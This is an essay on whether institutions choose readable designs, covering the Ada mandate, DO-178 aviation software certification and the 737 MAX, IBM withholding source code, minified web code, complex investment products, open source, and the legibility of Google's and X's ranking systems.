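Outside defence, few companies wanted Ada. It accounted for about 2 percent of computer applications in the United States. In two newspapers' job advertisements from 1996, Ada made up less than 3 percent of the mentions of programming languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23 percent. Programmers who expected to leave the defence industry had good reason to learn other languages. Companies that made new processors usually had a C compiler long before they had one for Ada.

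### Was Ada code cheaper or better?

The National Research Council collected what figures it could find. The costs below are per line of code, and the defects are per thousand lines.

| Software | Compared with | Cost, Ada | Cost, other | Defects, Ada | Defects, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and tools | C | $6.60 | $10.50 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Satellite flight dynamics | Fortran | 40% lower | | 2.1 | 4.8 |
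| Military information systems | C | $30 | $25 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Airborne and space weapons | C | $150 | $175 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ground-based weapons | C++ | $80 | $50 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A line of Ada and a line of C do different amounts of work, so these comparisons can mislead. The compiler data can be corrected for this. They come from Verdix, a company that had written more than a million lines in each language and averaged 109 lines per feature in Ada and 94 in C. A feature therefore cost about 109 × $6.62 = $722 in Ada and 94 × $10.52 = $989 in C, or 1.37 times as much. The C code also had nearly six times as many defects per feature.

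Verdix sold Ada compilers, and its programmers were unusually capable and rarely left. The flight-dynamics figures come from NASA, whose analysts at first credited Ada with large savings from reusing code. When NASA's Fortran programmers adopted the same approach to reuse, they saved about as much. According to both the Verdix and the NASA analyses, factors such as design, testing and having colleagues read the code mattered more than the language.

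The three military rows come from a proprietary database that the National Research Council could not examine. The Council's tables for telephone switches, drawn from another proprietary source, show lower costs and fewer defects for C++ than for Ada. But the differences closely tracked the average number of lines each language needs for the same function, so they may reflect little more than program length.

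The Council concluded that Ada code probably did have fewer defects, and that the evidence on cost was too weak to settle the matter. Two of the companies represented on its committee sold Ada products. Ada's legibility did make programs run slower at first. In a 1985 study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), experts gave Ada the highest score of five languages for reliability and the lowest for efficiency. By 1991, a second study rated it about as efficient as C++.

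### The end of the requirement

The Council advised the department to keep the Ada rule for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, where Ada had a good record and few commercial products existed. It recommended dropping the rule for payroll, logistics and similar work, because contractors could buy much of what they needed ready-made in other languages. It also recommended spending about $15 million a year on Ada tools and support, or else abandoning the requirement.

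Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, went further on 29 April 1997. His *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997) ended the requirement for all software, including weapons software. Project managers still had to consider Ada, but they could choose another language without a waiver, based on lifetime cost, risk and compatibility. According to the trade journalist John Keller, Paige thought engineers would accept Ada more readily as a recommendation than as an order. Ralph Crafts, who sold Ada tools, doubted that much would change, because he thought the department had never enforced the rule.

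The department did not provide the $15 million either. The office that had promoted Ada since 1980, on a budget of about $4 million a year, was due to close in September 1998, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998). By then defence programmers were increasingly turning to C and C++, which were cheaper to use. Lockheed Martin wrote much of the F-35 fighter's software in C++ and issued a long list of coding rules to stop programmers from using the language's more dangerous features.

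Ada survived as a specialist's language. *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world* (Keller, 2000) quoted one toolmaker whose Ada sales were growing by 40 to 50 percent a year. The same company admitted that overall demand was not growing quickly and that it was picking up business its competitors had abandoned. Some vendors thought the mandate had hurt Ada's reputation among engineers who resented being told what to use. The vendors had a commercial interest in telling a reporter that their market had a future, so their optimism is weak evidence.

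Boeing's civil division chose Ada in 1985 without any order from the Pentagon, for reasons that included understandability. Its suppliers used Ada in 60 percent of the systems on the 777 airliner. Most of the rest of the new code was in C. Boeing saw no correlation between the language used in a system and the problems found in it. Suppliers had to meet DO-178 in either language, which may be one reason the choice made so little difference.

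### What DO-178 requires

RTCA, an American non-profit that develops aviation standards, publishes DO-178, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12. The current version, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way to show that an aircraft's software is fit for its purpose. A company may propose another method, but it has to persuade the agency that the method is as good. Without the agency's approval, a company cannot sell the aircraft to airlines, so in practice DO-178 works as a mandate.

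Before engineers write the software, a safety assessment determines the worst thing that could happen if it failed. This sets the software's level, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet. One objective is that every piece of source code traces to a requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently | Code that tests must cover |
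|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | every condition |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | 18 | every decision |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | no set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | no set amount |

Most of the added work comes in the step from level D to level C, where the number of objectives more than doubles. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more of them need an independent check.

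### One requirement from start to finish

In an invented example, the high-level requirement for an altitude alert, R12, reads: "When altitude hold is on, the software shall sound the alert if the aircraft is more than 200 feet from the selected altitude or if the altitude reading is invalid."

The designers divide R12 into two low-level requirements, each precise enough to code from. R12.1 defines the deviation as the absolute difference between measured and selected altitude. R12.2 gives the rule for the alert. A programmer writes two lines of Ada and records which requirement each one implements.

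```
Deviation := abs (Measured - Selected);              -- R12.1
Alert := Hold_On and (Deviation > 200 or Invalid);   -- R12.2
```

Test engineers then write tests from the requirements, not from the code, so that they do not repeat the programmer's mistakes. With a selected altitude of 10,000 feet, the tests might include these four:

| Test | Altitude hold | Measured altitude | Reading | Expected result |
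|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 10,250 | valid | alert |
| 2 | off | 10,250 | valid | no alert |
| 3 | on | 10,100 | valid | no alert |
| 4 | on | 10,100 | invalid | alert |

A tool records which parts of the code the tests have run. At level C every statement must run at least once, and any single test achieves that here. At level B every decision must come out both true and false, so tests 1 and 3 are enough. At level A the engineers must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, a requirement called modified condition/decision coverage. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether altitude hold is on, tests 1 and 3 only in the deviation, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the reading is valid. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests to meet this requirement, four in this case, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ, or eight.

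If the engineers had run only the first three tests, the tool would have reported that no test showed that the reading's validity affected the alert. But coverage analysis cannot find missing code. If the programmer had forgotten "or Invalid", the first three tests would have passed and covered the shorter line completely. The engineers would find that mistake by following R12 forward and checking that each part has a test.

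Following the links backward, from code to requirements, catches the opposite mistake, which is code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the file also contains a line, left over from an older product, that mutes the alert below 500 feet. The line traces to no requirement, and no test written from the requirements exercises it. The team must either delete it or write a requirement that justifies it and test that requirement. The links also help the team find what a later change affects. If the limit rises to 300 feet, the team can follow them to R12.2, one line of code and test 1, whose expected result is now wrong.

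There is some evidence that the strictest tests are worth running. In 2000 Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson reported that the extra tests needed for level A coverage exposed important errors in a satellite's control software that ordinary functional testing had missed.

### What it costs, and the safety record

Estimates of the added cost come mostly from consultants who help companies comply, and who have an interest in telling clients that compliance is affordable with the right help. The estimates range from roughly 25 percent more than good ordinary practice, for an experienced team, to 150 percent more, for a team new to the standard. The added cost also depends on the baseline, since a careful company would do much of the testing anyway.

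Airliner software has a very good safety record. Reviewing it in 2011, the computer scientist John Rushby found no fatal airliner accident that investigators had blamed on software, though he discussed some alarming incidents. In 2008, for example, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than a hundred people, after its flight computers acted on false readings that their design did not screen out.

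Nobody can say how much of this record is due to DO-178, because almost all airliner software meets it, leaving no comparison group. Aircraft makers also install backup computers, change proven designs slowly and learn from a worldwide system of accident investigation, and pilots correct many faults before they do harm. Regulators want less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even if a fleet flew 100 million hours without one, we could be 95 percent confident only that the rate was below about 30 per billion hours.

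### The Boeing 737 MAX

If crews in the altitude example actually needed a warning at 100 feet, every link would still be in place and every test would still pass, because they all derive from the number in R12.

Boeing made a far more serious mistake of this kind with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made it handle differently when the nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, but later extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could act again after the pilots had countered it.

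In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew corrected it more than twenty times before losing control. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights MCAS did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong, partly because Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

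A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as one complete function in its certification documents, and that the fragmented documentation made it hard to judge whether the aircraft complied. The FAA had also authorised Boeing employees to review much of the documentation on its behalf.

The same aircraft had a fault that traceability should have caught, because the code, unlike MCAS, did not do what its requirement said. Boeing required a standard warning when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the supplier's display software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional gauge, which most had not. Boeing's engineers noticed the mismatch in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and the company put off the repair until a later software update.

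Boeing rewrote the MCAS requirements before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it.

### Why a trained network does not fit

Suppose an aircraft maker wants a camera system that finds the runway during an approach. If engineers wrote the software by hand, they could divide that requirement into smaller ones, such as finding straight edges, and link each to particular lines of code. They cannot do this with a trained network, because it has no source code of that kind.

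Coverage analysis tells engineers very little here as well. The code that runs a network consists largely of a few operations, repeated many times:

```
Sum := Sum + Weight (I) * Input (I);
if Sum < 0.0 then
   Sum := 0.0;
end if;
```

One photograph will probably run every line and make the condition come out both true and false many times. The team could then report full level A coverage of this code without knowing how the system performs in fog. DO-178C lets engineers check that the aircraft's computer holds exactly the numbers that training produced, but not whether those numbers are good.

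For small networks, engineers can sometimes prove that a property always holds. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University did so for several properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's 45 networks replaced about two gigabytes of lookup tables with less than three megabytes, so a manufacturer might want the less readable version. But each network had only five inputs, such as distance and speed. A camera image has many thousands, and nobody can define numerically exactly which images contain a runway.

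The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with an approach it calls learning assurance. It developed the idea with the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020, using a runway-finding network as the example, and set it out in concept papers in 2021 and 2024. Developers first define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as weather, lighting and types of runway. They must then show that the training and test data represent those conditions, record how they trained the network, test it on data kept separate from training, and verify it again once it runs on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on proposed detailed specifications based on this work, and it planned a second proposal to adapt them to different parts of aviation.

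A joint group of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has been writing the industry's counterpart, which will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2021 the group published a list of where existing standards fail for machine learning. It limited the first edition to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The group had still not published the standard at the end of 2025. The two efforts agree on the main change, which is to trace requirements to data and test results where engineers can no longer trace them to lines of code. A regulator could then follow how a company developed its network but not how the network finds a runway, so the network would still not be a legible design by the definition used here.

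### Requiring a tool or requiring evidence

Officials could easily check whether a program was written in Ada, but the department kept accepting and paying for software that broke the rule, so contractors lost little by ignoring it. Complying with the rule did not guarantee that software was readable. As commercial software improved, the rule also cut projects off from products written in other languages.

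DO-178 has aged better, largely because it does not require a particular programming language. Boeing's suppliers could use Ada or C on the 777, and could adopt better compilers and testing tools without waiting for a rule change. They still had to produce the required tests and records, because an airliner cannot earn money without approval. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles. The approval requirement also protects careful companies from being undercut, because every competitor has to pay for the tests and records and can pass at least some of the cost on to airlines and passengers.

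Judging safety evidence is harder than identifying a programming language. A regulator needs experts who can tell whether a safety analysis is thorough or merely long, and for MCAS the FAA relied heavily on the manufacturer's own staff. Passengers, who have the most to lose, cannot read the records because companies treat them as confidential. DO-178 therefore provides external legibility mainly to regulators.

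The two rules also affected less readable alternatives differently. Defence contractors could use C and C++ even while the Ada rule was in force, and used them more once it ended. In civil aviation, a company whose network finds runways better than conventional software cannot sell it for a critical function until regulators accept the company's evidence. Airlines have therefore had no chance to show whether they would give up traceable code for better performance.

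## Products that sellers made harder to read

Airlines cannot buy an airliner whose software lacks DO-178 records, but most buyers have no such protection if a seller makes a product harder to read. IBM supplied source code with its operating systems for decades, then began withholding it in 1983 because it wanted control over the code. Web developers strip the names and comments out of their code before visitors download it, to make pages faster. In the 2000s, European banks sold households investments with increasingly complicated formulas, probably to get higher margins.

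### IBM withdraws its source code

According to *Pragmatism, not ideology* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2009), IBM gave away its source code in the 1950s and wrote software with its customers. It still supplied source code with VM/370, a 1972 operating system that let one computer behave like several. Customers' programmers fixed bugs, added features and shared their changes. *VM and the VM Community* (Varian, 1997) recounts that IBM later built some of the most common changes into the product, including one that recorded each user's computer time on disk instead of on punched cards.

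On 8 February 1983, IBM announced that it would supply some new programs, and new versions of old ones, as "object code only", meaning machine instructions without the source code (IBM, 1983). It said this would protect its investment and technology. New licence terms also banned customers from translating the machine instructions back into readable code. In place of source code, IBM promised better diagnostic guides and "user exits", fixed points at which a program would run a customer's own code. An exit might let a customer add a check when someone logs on, but it would not help with a fault anywhere else in the program.

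*Session S987* (1988), a customer's notes from a meeting of the IBM user group SHARE, gives two reasons IBM made its software harder to read: to protect trade secrets and to stop customers from modifying the code. Both made commercial sense. IBM was accusing Fujitsu, a seller of compatible computers, of copying its operating systems, and modified programs were harder to support because IBM's next repair might not fit code the customer had rewritten.

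SHARE's members were furious, and a participant's recollection, *IBM policies on distribution of "source"*, describes protest buttons at a 1983 meeting. In February 1985 the group sent IBM a paper asking it not to kill the goose that laid the golden eggs, and IBM never replied. Varian, who worked at Princeton University and was on the customers' side, reports that customers had long, expensive waits for repairs they could have made themselves.

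The objection failed mainly because IBM's customers kept buying. VM had more than 10,000 installations in late 1985 and 20,000 licences by 1989. Customers with years of programs written for IBM's systems would have had to rewrite many of them to leave, which would probably have cost more than waiting for repairs. IBM also withdrew the source code one program at a time, and customers didn't need the source of every program. In SHARE's 1988 survey, they badly wanted the source of IBM's main operating system, MVS, but were content with a program called Assembler H and never looked at its code. Licences might have grown faster if IBM had kept supplying the source, but IBM couldn't observe any sales it lost this way.

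One customer protest did succeed. Two IBM laboratories were developing rival parts of VM, and around 1989 one of them shipped a component that shut itself down when run on the other laboratory's software. According to Varian, the laboratory withheld that module's source to hide this. Customers found out and complained on their electronic conference, and within three weeks IBM issued corrections, one of which restored the source. IBM made a significant portion of VM's source available again in the 1990s, though by 1997 licences had fallen to 14,000.

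### Web code in two versions

Most websites send JavaScript programs to the visitor's browser, which runs them. The function below adds up the prices in an order and charges for shipping if the total is under 50 euros.

```
// Orders of 50 euros or more ship free.
function totalWithShipping(prices, shippingFee) {
  let total = 0;
  for (const price of prices) {
    total += price;
  }
  if (total < 50) {
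    total += shippingFee;
  }
  return total;
}
```

Before publishing the page, the developer runs the code through a program called a minifier, which might produce this:

```
function t(n,e){let r=0;for(const o of n)r+=o;return r<50&&(r+=e),r}
```

With prices of 20 and 25 euros and a shipping fee of 5, both versions return 50. The minified version has 68 characters instead of 231. A browser can restore the line breaks but not the comment or the original names, so a reader has to guess that `e` is the shipping fee.

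Web servers usually compress files before sending them, which already removes much of the repetition in readable code, but minifying still makes the files smaller. The approximate sizes below are for version 3.7.1 of jQuery, a free library that many websites use.

| Version of jQuery | Full size | Size when compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 285 kB | 84 kB |
| Minified | 88 kB | 30 kB |

Minification cuts jQuery's compressed download by about 64 percent, partly because its programmers wrote long comments. On a slow connection of one megabit per second, this saves a visitor about 0.4 seconds. Some network protocols similarly save space by replacing text with binary codes.

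Developers can still work with the original code, because the minifier can also produce a source map, a file that links positions in the minified code to positions in the original. Here the map would link the `r` at character 61 to the word `total` on line 8. If a customer's browser reports an error at character 61, the company's engineers can go straight to line 8, which adds the shipping fee.

A company that minifies its code can publish the source map, which lets anyone see the original code in a browser's debugging tools, or keep the map on its own servers. jQuery's makers publish the readable code, so they don't minify it for secrecy. A company that keeps its map private saves just as much on debugging, and few of its customers would have read the code anyway. Because software produces the unreadable copy automatically, the company can keep a readable version for itself with almost no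 effort. Outsiders lose access to that version unless the company has a separate reason to provide it.

### Investments with complicated formulas

In 2007 the French bank Crédit Agricole sold households more than 2 billion euros of an eight-year investment called Jayanne 4. Buyers were guaranteed their money back, plus the larger of two returns. One was 5 percent for each of the first three years, plus 5 percent for each later year in which the worst-performing of four stock indices was at or above its starting level. The other was the average gain of all four indices, measured every six months and capped at 100 percent. At best, buyers would have doubled their money, a return of about 9 percent a year. Jayanne 4 paid 16 percent over the eight years, or less than 1.9 percent a year.

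The example comes from *Catering to investors through product complexity*, a 2016 working paper by Célérier and Vallée, who published a revised version in 2017. They analysed descriptions of 53,541 such products, which more than 400 distributors sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 for an estimated 1.45 trillion euros. They measured complexity by the number of features in each formula, the number of scenarios that affected the payout, and the length of the description. Banks' marketing often featured the "headline rate", which was the yearly return in the best case.

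Products with higher headline rates were more complex, and banks' margins rose with both the headline rate and the complexity. The complex products later paid investors less. Célérier and Vallée also cite Henderson and Pearson's estimate that banks overpriced 64 issues of one popular product by nearly 8 percent. Savings banks, whose customers mostly had low incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did.

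A complicated formula can serve the buyer, for example by protecting her capital while giving her part of the stock market's gains. Célérier and Vallée accept that this could explain why complexity increased over time and went together with risk. It does not explain why complex products earned banks more, or why complexity and the gap between headline rates and market rates both increased when market rates were low. When market rates are low, it is hard for a bank to offer a high headline rate without conditions. Suppose safe investments earn 2 percent. A bank can advertise 8 percent at about the same expected cost if the formula includes a condition that is met only one time in four and the buyer otherwise earns nothing. A buyer who looks mainly at the 8 percent may not notice how unlikely she is to receive it.

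Buyers also found out how a product had performed too late to punish a bad seller. The average product ran for 4.2 years, and for most products buyers could see the performance only at the end. European regulators required disclosure, but a 2007 directive on fees may have encouraged banks to move their margin into the formula, where buyers could not see it as a fee. The same directive treated most of these products as "non-complex". In 2010, France's regulator limited formulas to three features if the investor could lose capital.

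### Why a rival may gain nothing by explaining

Economists have worked out several reasons why an honest competitor might not expose such products and win over their customers.

Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison studied companies that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a price-comparison site, in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009). Buyers of the cheapest modules compared prices so closely that a seller who raised its price by 1 percent lost more than 20 percent of its sales. A seller that maximises profit will set its margin so that

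margin as a share of price = 1 ÷ percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1 percent

If a seller loses 20 percent of its sales when it raises its price by 1 percent, its most profitable margin is only 5 percent of the price. If it makes comparison harder, so that the same increase loses it only 5 percent of its sales, it can charge a margin of 20 percent. Some online sellers of computer memory modules advertised very low prices and charged a lot for shipping. Others advertised a poor module to attract buyers to their sites, then offered them better ones at a higher margin. This also reduced the incentive to compete on the advertised price, since a price cut mostly brought in bargain hunters who would not buy the better module.

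*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) offers another explanation. In its example, a room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book, but each later spends $20 on them. The extras cost Hilton nothing, so competition pushes its advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for a room with the extras included and warns everyone about Hilton's extra charges. Hilton's guests learn from the warning to avoid the extras, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10.

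| Cost to the guest | Hilton | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the extras without having planned to | $80 + $20 = $100 | $100 |
| Knows about the extras and avoids them | $80 + $10 = $90 | $100 |

The guests who understand the warning stay at Hilton, because it is now $10 cheaper for them. Transparent gains no customers, and Hilton loses $20 on each guest who avoids the extras, so neither hotel has a reason to educate guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The curse lasts only while enough guests remain unaware, because otherwise Hilton would have to raise its price. If all guests assumed that hidden charges were high, hotels would disclose them.

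Gabaix and Laibson's remark about mutual funds fits retail investments better than the hotel example does, because a buyer cannot avoid a margin that the bank has built into the formula. If a fund company teaches an investor that picking stocks doesn't work and that fees matter, she will probably buy a cheap index fund, on which companies earn little. A bank that explained complicated formulas might likewise teach its customers to buy something less profitable for the bank.

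### Code that companies pay to keep open

Open-source software is the best evidence that companies will pay for something readable without a mandate. Its licences let anyone read the source code, change it and pass it on. Salon's *How Big Blue fell for Linux* (2000) reported that software companies were still divided about the idea, but all of them had executives or engineers who saw a clear business case for it. IBM, which had withdrawn its own source code 17 years earlier, became a major backer of the open-source operating system Linux. A ZDNet commentary reposted on Linux.com put IBM's commitment at $1 billion.

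One reason companies pay for code that competitors can use for free is that they can share its maintenance. If a company repairs a fault in Linux and keeps the repair private, its engineers might spend three days fitting it into each new release. Getting the repair into the public version might take five days once, and other people would then maintain it. Publishing would save work by the second release, when keeping the repair private would have taken six days. Linux's licence adds some pressure, because anyone who distributes a modified version must offer the source to those who receive it. No government imposes this rule, but a company that builds on Linux cannot opt out of it.

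IBM also made money from what it sold alongside Linux, since customers who pay nothing for an operating system have more to spend on computers, consulting and other programs. IBM did not open those other programs to the same extent. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2006 that IBM still earned about a quarter of its revenue, and a much larger share of its profit, from proprietary software. *How open is open enough* (West, 2003) describes several computer makers making the same compromise, because openness attracts users but a company needs to control something to profit from them.

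Open source code frees customers from lock-in. West and Dedrick interpret the rapid adoption of Linux partly as a reaction to standards owned by a single company. A Linux customer who is unhappy with one supplier can hire another with access to the same code, which IBM's VM customers could not do. This option is valuable even to a customer who never reads the code.

These incentives do not always produce enough maintenance. OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts traffic for much of the web, had one full-time employee and received about $2,000 a year in donations before April 2014. That month researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for two years. Google, Microsoft, IBM and other companies then pledged money for OpenSSL and similar projects.

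### Open models that nobody can read

Some AI companies publish the weights of their trained networks. Customers can run these networks on any supplier's computers, which reduces some lock-in, and the companies can sell computing time or support. Neither benefit requires a design that lets people follow how the network reaches its outputs.

Shared maintenance depends on people being able to read what they maintain. A repair to Linux might change twenty lines, which other engineers can check before accepting the repair. If two companies retrain the same network to correct different faults, each may change millions of numbers. Engineers can combine the results and test them, but they cannot tell by reading the numbers whether both corrections still work. Competitors do share the readable software around their networks. In 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch, its software for building and training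 networks, to a foundation whose board included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Several organisations could maintain a model made of points or rules together, as they do Linux, if they all need it and none uses it to compete with the others. Hospitals that estimate the risk of the same operation are good candidates. Lenders are less likely to cooperate, because a bank that predicts defaults better than its competitors can earn more by keeping its model to itself.

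## Search and feed ranking at Google and X

Google keeps its search ranking formulas secret. In early 2025 its engineers could still read most of them, which they said helped them fix problems. X (formerly Twitter) published the code of its feed in January 2026, but a trained neural network that nobody can read now does most of the ranking.

The account of Google comes from an antitrust case in which a US court ruled, in August 2024, that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. While the two sides were arguing over remedies, Google's lawyers and consultants and an expert witness, James Allan, held calls with two Google engineers. The government later released notes of both calls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) deals mostly with how engineers design the parts of the ranking system. The U.S. Department of Justice's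 *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) deals mostly with how they inspect the result.

### Building a signal by hand

A signal is a number that describes one aspect of a web page, such as how closely its words match a search. Google uses more than 100 basic signals. Kim said that engineers had hand-crafted almost all of Google's signals, except for RankBrain and DeepRank, which rely on language models.

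To make a signal, engineers study data on pages, clicks and the ratings of human evaluators. They then choose a curve that turns a measurement into a score, and decide where the curve should rise. Kim mentioned the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (x − m)))

Here x is the measurement, m is the value of x at which the score reaches 0.5, and k determines how steeply the score rises around m. One of Google's measurements is how long visitors stay on a page before they return to the search results. The public version of the notes leaves out Google's real curves, but suppose engineers set m at 30 seconds and k at 0.1. A 10-second visit then scores 0.12, a 30-second visit 0.50, and a 60-second visit 0.95. Staying longer than a minute adds almost nothing to the score, because the visitor has probably found what she wanted.

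In the extreme case, an engineer picks the midpoint by eye. For most signals, engineers use regression, a statistical method that finds the values that best fit the data. The curve is readable either way, because it has only two adjustable numbers, each with a plain meaning.

Kim described links from other pages, the words on the page, and clicks as fundamental signals. Google combines at least these three into a measure of how relevant a page is to a search. Engineers kept changing that measure until about 2020. Google also estimates how trustworthy the page is, using a separate score that mostly stays the same across searches.

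### Why the wrong page came first

During his call, Nayak searched for "james allan umass" and opened Google's internal debugging window. It showed how Google had expanded the search, for example by turning "umass" into "University of Massachusetts". A table below that listed the ten results, with each page's total score and its score on every top-level signal. A top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of basic signals. Engineers can select any two results and see which signals account for the difference.

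The invented example below scores two search results by adding up weight × log₂(signal) for three signals, each between 0 and 1. Someone has searched for how to clean a kettle. One result is a repair shop's guide, and the other is from a content farm, a site that publishes many cheap articles to attract visitors and show them ads.

| Signal | Weight | Guide's signal | Guide's points | Farm's signal | Farm's points |
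|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links from other pages | 2 | 0.25 | −4.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Words that match the search | 1 | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Length of visits | 1 | 0.95 | −0.1 | 0.12 | −3.1 |
| Total | | | −5.1 | | −4.1 |

The content farm wins by one point, although visitors leave its page after 10 seconds. An engineer can see that links gave it a four-point lead and that short visits reduced that lead by only three. She finds that most of the links come from other sites with the same owner. If she changes the signal to count those sites as one, the farm's link signal might drop to 0.25 and its total to −8.1, which would put the guide first. The other two rows stay the same, and she can rerun other searches to check that the change hasn't harmed them.

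Google also designs each signal to push a page's ranking in a consistent direction, so an engineer who raises a signal knows whether the page will move up or down. In a deep network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

Kim gave debugging as the reason for this design: "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix." For example, he recalled that content farms paid students 50 cents an article, and that Google set up a page-quality team in response. Nayak described a signal that compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. Because people tend to click the first result, the signal favoured results already at the top, so an engineer wrote a version that allowed for position. Google also changed its ranking after reports that a Holocaust denier's page came first for "did the Holocaust occur". These examples show that engineers could make such repairs,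 but not that they made them faster than they could have with a learned system.

### Bing, the lawsuit and the monopoly

According to Kim, Microsoft's search engine Bing relied on very complex machine-learned functions, so its engineers had trouble knowing where to fix problems, and deep learning had made this worse. He considered Google's approach a big advantage over Bing and others.

Google had a reason to emphasise its engineers' work. It was arguing against having to share search and click data with competitors, and its argument was stronger if that data would let competitors copy years of careful work. Kim said several times that a signal had been hard to develop but would be easy to reverse engineer. Nayak said that competitors wouldn't even need Google's signals, because they could train a network to imitate its results. In September 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of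 the data anyway.

Still, Google's side marked the notes highly confidential, so they were not publicity, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025) lists both among the government's exhibits. The preference for readable signals is more believable than the comparison with Bing, because Kim worked for Google and the notes contain no figures on how long either company took to fix a fault. Bing also had far fewer searches to learn from, while Google paid Apple and other companies to make Google the default search engine.

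Google handled about 90 percent of American searches, so few users would have left even if readable signals had made its results slightly worse. Google's choice is therefore weaker evidence about competitive markets than early customers' choice of Fortran, because they could easily have kept writing assembly code.

### Google's learned signals

Even then, Google did not rely on readable signals alone. RankEmbed, one of its main learned signals, converts the search and each page into long lists of numbers. It multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. With lists of only three numbers, a search of (0.3, −0.8, 0.5) and a page of (0.6, −0.5, 0.2) would score

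0.18 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.68

An engineer can see that the second position contributed the most, just as she could compare rows in the kettle example, but that position has no name because nobody decided what it should stand for. Nayak said that RankEmbed was extremely fast and worked well for common searches but could do badly on rare ones.

Google tried to recover some readability in DeepRank, which is based on BERT, a language model it released in 2018. Its engineers found that they could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled traditional signals, and that combining these parts with the traditional signals improved the results. Kim also mentioned a related system, eDeepRank, which is meant to make signals from language models more transparent, though he knew little about it. This extra work is good evidence that Google's engineers wanted readable parts. But a part that resembles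 a familiar signal may still differ from what the network computes, which was Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations.

Nayak also said that Google was rethinking search "from the ground-up", with language models in a larger role. The review covered how Google finds and ranks pages and displays the results. One constraint was the computing time that language models need. Google has since expanded the answers that language models write above or in place of its list of links. Outsiders can't tell from this change how Google chooses the pages underneath, and Google does not publish its ranking code, so they had no easy way to tell how many of the hand-crafted signals were still in use by late 2026.

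### What X published

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. That system already used a neural network to predict how a user would react to a post, but engineers had designed its hundreds of input features and set the weight of each predicted reaction by hand. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and that the trained model and the data were missing from the release.

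Outsiders found some revealing lines in the 2023 code, including one that identified posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, but they disagreed about what that line meant. Wiedemann wrote in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the old code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. helloai wrote in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* that the line was part of the software that collects statistics.

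X replaced the system and published the new code on 20 January 2026. In its *x-algorithm* repository, xAI says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Tesla had made a similar change in its driving software. X adapted its new network, Phoenix, from the Grok language model. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. It uses a user's past likes, replies and other actions to predict how she will react to each new post.

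The January code specified the network's structure and how to run it. PPC Land (2026) found no trained network, training data or advertising code, although Musk had promised ten days earlier to release the code for recommending ads. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that X also left out the weights of the predicted reactions "for security reasons". The new release revealed less about these weights than the 2023 one.

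Two larger releases followed, on 15 May and 13 August. The May release included a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone could run. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, found the weights. An anonymous guide, *What's missing*, lists what X still withheld in August.

| | January | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions that Phoenix predicts | 15 | 19 | about 60 |
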